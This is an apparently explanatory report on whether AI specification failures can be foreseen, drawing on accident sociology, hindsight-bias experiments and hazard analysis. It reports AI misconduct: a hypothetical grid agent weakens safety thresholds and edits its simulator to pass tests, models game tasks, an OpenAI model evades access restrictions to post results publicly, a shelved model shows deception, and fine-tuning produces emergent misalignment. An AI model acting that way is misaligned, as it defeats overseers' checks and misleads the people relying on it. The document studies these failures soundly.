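Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to produce catastrophic results. Their example is a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid. Its designers reward it for keeping outages low and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could rule out this behaviour once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

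They support this with a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the many alternatives the designer has to supply, because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

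The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that a score of 0.5 counts as safe, that optimising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001, and that p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. The bound reaches terabytes for a single outcome only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have more structure than that. For example, someone who objects to a blackout in one city will usually object to one in another. It is therefore better to read the bound as describing when listing failures becomes hopeless than as evidence that real designers are in that position.

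### What a reviewer can do with a general warning

One objection to this view is that a reviewer who reports only that an objective "will go wrong somewhere" gives the team nothing to fix.

Amodei and colleagues partly answered this in 2016, when they considered the suggestion that bad objectives are just mistakes by individual designers. They replied that the mistakes have several general causes. One is that an agent may see only part of what matters, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is a feedback loop, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and makes them more popular. A reviewer can check an objective for each cause, which is more specific than a general warning and close to what safety engineers recommend.

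Alignment researchers also reply that some precautions work even when developers don't know where the failure will occur. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which removes the incentive to chase rare, enormous payoffs but would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. They also suggest trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that developers monitor so they can stop an agent that exploits one, though a capable agent might recognise and avoid them. Arbital recommends restricting an AI to approved kinds of behaviour instead of banning bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues recommend checking a trained policy before deployment when its reward was learned from data.

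Developers can also optimise less, by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, some proxy and level of optimisation will do better than acting with no information, even if the designer can convey very little. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't show which proxy or level to choose, and they acknowledge that holding an agent back also limits how useful it can be.

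The general prediction has held up well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of their eight settings. Telling models not to exploit particular features of the task, or letting them give up, reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. They also found that after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in coding tasks but only 43 percent in other tasks, which would matter to a team deciding where to focus its monitoring.

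## The view that some failures must be discovered in use

A team that knows about reward hacking can watch for it without knowing which trick a model will find, but it can't watch for a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Some sociologists who study accidents consider such failures unavoidable, because reviewers can list only what their knowledge lets them imagine. OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing AI systems in stages and learning from how people use them.

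### Normal accidents

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults, each harmless alone, sometimes combine into a disaster. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells one of his examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the control room light that showed this. Then a relief valve stuck, and a faulty light showed its position incorrectly. The operators could not work out what was happening in time to protect the reactor.

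Each of these faults was ordinary, and a large plant always has some. The difficulty is that faults can combine in so many ways. If a plant had only 1,000 parts that could each be slightly out of order, there would be about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, and a reviewer who considered one combination per second would need roughly 260,000 years. Investigators could see which faults mattered only after the accident, because nothing had distinguished them beforehand from the many other irregularities.

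Perrow thought that two properties make these accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, where the parts of a system affect one another in unexpected or hard-to-see ways. The second is tight coupling, where effects spread quickly and automatically, leaving people little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department won't bring down the physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that no amount of good management could rule out accidents there.

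He did not think most disasters were of this kind, and excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Reviewers also don't have to examine every combination, since they can start from an outcome such as a loss of cooling and work backwards. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise this debate for using ambiguous key concepts and confusing reliability with safety. The distinction matters for AI because a system such as the CoastRunners boat can fail while every part works as built.

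### Epistemic accidents

Downer proposed a second kind of unavoidable accident, which fits specification failures better. On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died.

The designers had planned for tears in the aircraft's skin. They divided it into 10-inch panels with straps that would redirect a crack, so that a small flap would open and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them well before they reached that length. On the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches.

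Boeing had tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. It had also pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice its intended life, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air. Its metal sheets had not bonded properly, so salt water had got between them.

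Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a belief behind the design was false, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. Accidents of this kind tend to recur until someone finds the cause, whereas the exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never happen again. When metal fatigue brought down a de Havilland Comet in 1954, the wreck sank and investigators could not tell what had happened. A second Comet crashed from the same cause four months later.

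A reward function also depends on the belief that the proxy will keep tracking the goal in untested conditions. Whether the designers had good enough reasons for such a belief is often debatable, as it is for Aloha. The accident investigators faulted the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that flaws in some early 737s caused cracking. A reviewer might have asked for a test on an old, corroded, badly glued fuselage. Downer replies that every test leaves something out, and that engineers must decide what to leave out using the same theories that may be wrong. Boeing later tested an old airframe, but that one was properly bonded and had not been flying in Hawaii.

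Downer's general argument does not depend on Aloha. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, then some accidents must be epistemic. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessment because tests and models have limits. This establishes that epistemic accidents exist, but not how common they are. Downer writes that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational errors. He offers no rule for telling these accidents from epistemic ones, since epistemic accidents also look foreseeable afterwards.

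### The argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and using the experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects a continuous series of systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post also says that theory is not enough: "We do not assume we can predict all future challenges in AI alignment".

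OpenAI had some experience to support this. In an earlier post on lessons learned since opening access to its language models in 2020, it reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". That evidence concerns harmful users rather than faulty objectives, but it shows that developers can misjudge which problems to expect.

The argument works only if lessons from one system apply to the next. Aircraft manufacturers keep their lessons applicable by changing designs slowly. According to Downer, they were slow to adopt composite materials because doing so meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminium behaves. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems, and AI developers change their systems much faster than aircraft makers do. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

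Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who thought the post favours releasing a model unless there is conclusive evidence of immediate danger. Such a standard would conflict with the post's argument that many failures are impossible to predict. If that is true, there will seldom be conclusive evidence of them before release. The post does allow for restricting risky models to trusted users or controlled settings.

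Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's position in *Our principles*. He wrote that as AI advances, "its emergent behaviors will become increasingly difficult to predict", and called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out. He added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected developers would at times have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

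OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that appeared during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post a task's results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task came from a public benchmark whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got past restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results on GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

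That is surely right about a fixed set of tests, but a reviewer who read both sets of instructions could have noticed that they conflicted. Alignment researchers had also already warned that more capable systems would find more loopholes, and OpenAI discovered the problem before releasing the model to the public. The case is therefore good evidence that developers need to watch a trained model at work, but weaker evidence that they need the public's help to find such problems.

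A month later, OpenAI partly retreated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It also acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. Studying a model inside the company therefore doesn't fully avoid the risk either.

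The slowdown did not end releases. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards for releasing that model. But on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI found this problem without releasing the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. By late November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), staff at both companies feared that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. If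 they are right, developers will have to learn about those models without releasing them.

### Emergent misalignment

Perhaps the best AI example of a failure that an ordinary checklist would have missed is what researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, meaning that they trained existing models further on this narrower set of examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises their finding that this training can make a model broadly misaligned when it answers open-ended questions about power, harm or social views.

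Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. Betley and colleagues later emphasised that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A developer who tested only for such refusals could therefore conclude that the model was safe.

Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on its old code without noticing the security flaws. The written objective would be to produce code like the examples, and the model might do that very well. A reviewer who inspected the examples could predict that the model would write insecure code. To predict that it would also give bad answers about power or society, the reviewer would need to know how training on one subject affects behaviour on others. In this respect the problem resembles goal misgeneralisation.

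Still, Betley and colleagues found the effect through an experiment, without any company having to release a product. Anyone who asked a fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects could have found it too. The difficulty was thinking to ask, as it was with the targets in CoastRunners.

The discovery also made later cases easier to predict. Another team produced emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. This very small add-on adjusts one of the model's tables of numbers, using two lists of numbers multiplied together.

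In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies across questions. They could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after narrow fine-tuning by using its internal activity, recorded before the fine-tuning, as it processed each question. This is much more specific than a general warning, but a developer would have had little reason to look for such a signal before knowing that emergent misalignment existed.

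### What learning from use costs

Once someone has identified and published the cause of a new kind of failure, reviewers can add it to a checklist. Many AI failures repeat earlier ones, as the CoastRunners boat repeated the failure of the circling bicycle. How often developers have to discover failures in use therefore depends on how often new kinds appear compared with how often old ones recur.

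Use can also reveal failures slowly and unreliably. The Aloha aircraft flew for 19 years before its fuselage tore. Downer thinks that if it had disappeared over the ocean, other aircraft would surely have failed in the same way. An AI system's failures can be harder to spot than a torn fuselage, particularly when the system scores well on the measure its developers track.

The people harmed by failures discovered in use may not be the ones who chose to deploy the system. Downer attributes much of the reliability of modern aircraft to lessons from hundreds of accidents and thousands of deaths. Software failures are usually less deadly, but they can reach many people quickly, as when a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a service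 with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Developers therefore have good reason both to keep monitoring after release and to start with a small release that they can reverse.

### Where the three views disagree

Few people hold any of the three views without qualification. Safety engineers monitor systems in use, Downer thinks many accidents are preventable, and OpenAI tests models before releasing them. They differ mainly in how much they expect from each method, which depends on how they answer five factual questions.

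| Question | If systematic review finds most failures | If only the kind of failure is foreseeable | If some failures must emerge in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does hindsight inflate foreseeability? | Only a little, so most failures that look obvious afterwards were avoidable | Enough to make a particular exploit look obvious | A great deal, because the warning signs had no clear meaning beforehand |
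| What does structured review catch? | Most failures | General causes, but few particular exploits | Familiar failures, but not those that follow from a reasonable false belief |
| Do audits of an objective find what optimisation finds? | Mostly, even with simple comparisons | Only partly, because training searches far more behaviours | Only partly, and they miss effects outside the objective |
| Do tests before release predict use? | Yes, if they cover the hazards that reviewers listed | Often, but less well as systems become more capable | Not well enough to replace monitored use, even when they simulate it |
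| What did people know in real cases? | Someone had usually identified the flaw or could easily have done so | Developers knew the general risk but not the mechanism | Developers had sound reasons to expect success |

The question about hindsight also applies to much of the other evidence. Like HSE's analysts, Downer already knew the outcome when he judged whether anyone could have foreseen the Aloha accident.

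## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of foreseeability

Psychologists have measured hindsight bias since the 1970s, mostly with wars, political events and medical cases. None of the experiments below involved an AI system, but they give some idea of how far to trust people who call a specification failure obvious after hearing about it.

### Two ways to measure the bias

In the hypothetical design, some people judge an event without knowing its outcome, and others who know the outcome try to judge the event as if they did not. The design builds on a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the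 same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events. The estimate was higher among those told the outcome in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

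The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to set it aside. Some had to answer as they would have without knowing it, and others had to guess the answers of students who did not know it. These tasks are closer to what happens after an AI failure, when people say what they would have noticed or what the designers should have noticed. The instructions helped very little. Students' estimates of the reported outcome's likelihood were higher than those of students who had not been told an outcome in 13 of 16 comparisons in one experiment and 14 of 16 in the other,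 by averages of 9.2 and 8.7 percentage points. The effect was not uniform, though. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8 percent chance, almost the same as the 29.4 percent given by students who had not been told an outcome.

In the memory design, the same people make a prediction and later try to recall it. Fischhoff and Beyth used this design in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), the technical report behind a 1975 paper, to study predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, without warning, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to recall or reconstruct their estimates.

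About three-quarters of the students mostly overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent showed the expected bias of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers. On those lines, an event originally given a 20 percent chance was remembered as having been given about 61 percent if the student thought it had happened, and about 20 percent if not.

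### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three components, which the CoastRunners boat can illustrate. The first is distorted memory, which could lead an engineer to wrongly remember warning about the reappearing targets. The second is a belief that the outcome was inevitable, such as a colleague's view that such targets were bound to make a boat circle. The third is a belief that the outcome was foreseeable, such as a reader's certainty that they could have predicted the circling.

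People can misremember when they knew something. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people gave repeated estimates while watching or reading about a short sequence of events, then tried to reproduce those estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered the pattern of their estimates well but placed it too early. This matters because a problem counts as foreseen rather than discovered only if someone recognised it before a given deadline. An engineer who began to worry about the targets while watching the boat train might sincerely recall worrying before training began.

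The components can also move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, ratings of foreseeability fell by an average of 12.6 points once people knew the outcome, and ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5. Yet the same people's memories of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome. A large bias in memory therefore doesn't prove that judgements of foreseeability are equally biased. This is a problem because most of the research measures either memory or estimated probability, as Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) point out in their overview in *Hindsight Bias*.

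Judgements of foreseeability also depend on who is judging. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of a situation that went wrong tend to say they could never have foreseen it, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. If this holds for AI, developers will understate how foreseeable their own failures were and outside commentators will overstate it, so neither group's opinion can safely replace a record made at the time.

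### How large the bias is

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias has a modest average effect. In one, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision in some situations and the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people in others.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = .39 (95 percent confidence interval .36 to .42). d is the difference between the average answers with and without knowledge of the outcome, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The earlier figure of r = .17 corresponds to a d of about .35, so the two analyses largely agree.

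One way to interpret d is to pick one person who knows the outcome and one who does not, both at random, and ask how often the first gives the outcome the higher probability. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.39 / 1.41) ≈ 0.61

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The person who knows the outcome therefore gives the higher number about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. Many individual verdicts would hardly change. But the errors lean in one direction, so asking more people who know the outcome does not average them away.

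Hindsight bias may be relatively small for AI specification failures, which are real events that most people would call bad. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the height of a tower, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

Results from recent replications vary more than the narrow confidence interval would suggest. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect than average, d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between the groups, and an effect of d = 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight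 is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but the description is so similar that it probably comes from the same Brazilian project. One failed replication doesn't overturn a bias that has been found in so many settings, but the size of the bias in any new setting is uncertain.

### A drawbridge judged before and after a flood

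When the evidence is nearly balanced, a modest change in estimated probability can change the verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a legal case about precautions, which closely resembles the question whether a developer should have fixed an objective.

In one study, 76 Stanford students listened to a 30-minute recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and flood nearby property. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, while a flood would cost $1 million. Under a standard legal test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability, so the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent.

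The evidence left room for disagreement. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter over ten years, while a retired inspector recalled four or five cases over 40 years.

One group took the role of a planning committee before any flood. The others acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired the operator, given what it knew at the time. The judge warned one group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone.

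| Condition | Participants who thought the precaution was required |
|---|---|
| Before a flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After a flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| After a flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Most jurors found the city negligent for a decision that three-quarters of the planners had supported. The average bias from the meta-analysis would have raised the share from 24 percent to only about 38 percent, again assuming bell curves. But the experiment was small. With both groups of jurors combined, the gap was 33 points, and the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 points.

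Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may direct attention to blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. But people who review an AI failure are usually looking for a cause or a culprit too, so the result would still be relevant to them even if this difference in setting contributed to it. Kamin and Rachlinski also tested students individually, whereas real jurors deliberate.

### Surprise and explanation

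A surprising outcome might prevent the bias, because people would remember being surprised. Fischhoff and Beyth found something like this in one class, where about 60 percent of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that did not happen, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that Nixon's trips had produced less than many observers expected, and that the students remembered their surprise.

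A surprise can also strengthen hindsight bias, but according to Roese and Vohs, only when people find an explanation for what happened. Blank and colleagues describe the findings on surprise as mixed, so it is hard to say exactly when the bias will reverse, but this seems most likely when the outcome remains puzzling.

Most famous specification failures stop being puzzling once explained. The boat's behaviour seems bizarre until we learn that the targets reappear and give points again, and then it seems almost inevitable. Seeing the failure may strengthen this impression. Roese and Vohs report an experiment on road accidents in which a computer animation more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. Someone who first learns about the boat from a video of it going round in circles may be affected in a similar way.

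### What reduces the bias

The judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment made almost no difference. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that warning people generally has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite failed attempts to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers.

Explaining how things could have turned out differently works better. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Requiring some of them to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right reduced their bias but did not eliminate it. The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study had asked jurors to do something similar, but they did not have to state any reasons, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that some never did the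 exercise.

Roese and Vohs recommend limiting the exercise to two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. The alternatives should also include more than the missing fix. "If they had rewarded each target only once, the boat would have finished" identifies a simple cause of the failure, and Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts can strengthen the bias. It would be more useful to ask how the same reward could have produced a boat that raced properly, for instance on a course with no lagoon.

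Attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to consider other outcomes. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, taken together, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show a smaller bias than other studies.

A simpler method is to ask for both judgements. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first estimated an outcome's probability with hindsight, giving an average of 58.85 percent. When the experimenters then asked the same people for a foresight estimate, the average fell to 49.22 percent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. This suggests that people can allow for what they know if the question makes the distinction clear. However, they may have lowered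 their estimates because being asked again implied that they should, not because they recovered their earlier view.

Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham linked expertise to a smaller bias, but that Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think experts do better where they get frequent, clear feedback on their predictions, as weather forecasters do. An engineer who writes down expectations and then inspects hundreds of trained agents gets this kind of feedback, unlike someone who reads only about the spectacular failures.

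### Why an inflated verdict can still be right

People exaggerate how foreseeable an event was once they know it happened, but the event may still have been foreseeable. Six of the 25 students on the planning committee wanted to hire the operator before any flood had happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the majority may have been wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The gap between the groups shows that knowing the outcome changed the verdict, but it does not show which verdict was correct.

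In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 to 3.5. Suppose a reviewer says after a failure that its chance had been 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds to correct for hindsight gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent, which would still have justified action. Averages from short passages about wars and riots can't give an exact correction for AI failures, but they don't justify dismissing the reviewer's judgement altogether. They also don't justify dismissing HSE's judgement that people could have anticipated most of the defects behind its 34 incidents.

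Even a correct judgement that a failure was foreseeable leaves out what preventing it would have cost. Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) gives the example of the Challenger disaster, which investigators traced to a rubber seal that lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs, but Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals.

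Readers of the post objected that hindsight is sometimes valid. One wrote that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism before September 2001 had apparently worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. Someone replied by asking which 50 other things they had been worried about. A specific warning is good evidence that someone foresaw the event, but whether it was unreasonable to ignore it also depends on how many similar warnings were false alarms.

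### Learning from an outcome

After an event, it is often correct to raise the estimated chance of it happening again. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with unknown proportions of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the fifth ball will be blue is then 50 percent. If it is blue, the estimate for the sixth draw should rise to 4/7, or about 57 percent, assuming every proportion was equally likely at the start. But 50 percent was still the right estimate before the fifth draw.

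Roese and Vohs make the same distinction. Knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for current and future decisions, but leads to error when people use it to judge what someone should have known earlier. After the CoastRunners case, designers were right to become more suspicious of game scores and to check the next game for rewards that reappear. But the outcome alone does not show that OpenAI's team should already have been that suspicious.

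In practice, learning from an outcome can be hard to separate from misremembering what one believed before it. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects improved, but their memories of their original estimates also shifted towards the correct values. A team that has learned a lot from a failure may therefore give an unreliable account of what it knew before.

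### Evidence from before the outcome

People can't reliably set aside what they know, so opinions formed after a failure can't establish whether it was foreseeable. That question has to be answered with evidence from before the outcome, or with judgements from people who don't know the outcome.

Dated documents, which don't depend on memory, are the most widely available evidence of this kind. Klassen's slides on the circling bicycle show that the idea behind the boat's failure was circulating before OpenAI published its post, but not that anyone had applied it to CoastRunners. Knowing the outcome can still bias the search, because it determines which documents look relevant. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the warnings before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A fair search would therefore record warnings that proved wrong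 and cover projects that succeeded as well as those that failed.

Sealed predictions avoid this problem because forecasters have to choose what to warn about before training or release. A prediction can cover the mechanism, the particular behaviour and its rate, and a later reader can score each part. The reader has to use the written record rather than the forecaster's memory. Fischhoff and Beyth found that students who had stated predictions before Nixon's trips were about as biased as students who only reconstructed afterwards what they would have said. The original answers also revealed mistakes that were missing from the students' recollections. Ten percent of the events that students had called impossible happened, as far as the students knew, but almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely did.

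Reviewers who do not know the outcome are a third source. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors would judge a defendant's precautions before learning what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial.

The outcome is easier to hide from reviewers of AI objectives. An organiser can give them a reward function and a description of its environment, mixed in with others that worked well, so that reviewers can't infer from the request that the objective failed. Knox and colleagues came close to this when they checked published driving rewards that they had not selected for failure. Famous cases, such as the boat-racing game, are unsuitable because reviewers would recognise them. Such a test is also limited in what it can show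 about the past. Today's reviewers have learned about reward hacking from a decade of examples, so they may catch a flaw in a 2016 objective that reviewers at the time would have missed.

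## What structured hazard analysis finds and misses

Hospitals and engineering firms have long used structured hazard analysis, which produces evidence less prone to hindsight bias. A team works through a process or machine in a set order and lists the ways it could fail. Researchers can then compare the list with the failures that staff report, or with another team's list for the same system. The list's catch rate is the share of actual failures that appear on it.

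### Three ways to list hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe five steps. An organisation chooses a risky process, then brings together people from the different jobs involved. They draw the process as a flowchart and list the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects. Next they score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), probability (P) and how hard it would be to detect (D), and multiply the scores:

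risk priority number = S × P × D

Finally, they recommend changes, using these numbers to decide what to tackle first.

The multiplication has no sound basis, because the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues compare two failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8, with severity listed first. Both come to 192, but if the team raises each severity score by one point, the first total rises to 256 and the second only to 216. A team can therefore list a serious failure and still neglect it. In a British radiotherapy department, the failure "wrong patient called for treatment" scored 10 for severity but only 2 on each of the other two scales. Its total of 40 put it 31st out of 36.

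The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker. A facilitator takes a group through the same kind of process map and asks at each step what would happen if something departed from normal practice. If a clinic's first step is to obtain a list of patients, the facilitator asks what would happen if nobody obtained it. The group discusses the consequences and ranks the risks by severity.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), set out in a handbook by Leveson and John Thomas, looks for harm that can occur even when every part works. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. First, the analyst names the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. Second, the analyst diagrams who or what gives commands to which parts of the system, and what information comes back. Third, the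 analyst asks whether each command could cause a hazard if it were missing, given at all, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

### A reward function as a control system

None of these methods was designed for reward functions, but STPA adapts to them fairly easily. For the CoastRunners boat, the loss would be a boat that cannot race, and the hazard would be a high score without progress along the course. The points act as commands to the agent because they determine which actions training makes more likely.

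| STPA's question about the points | Answer for CoastRunners |
|---|---|
| Could it be unsafe not to give them? | The boat earns nothing for getting nearer the finish. |
| Could it be unsafe to give them? | The boat earns points for a target it has already hit. |
| Could they come at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The boat can earn points without following the course. |
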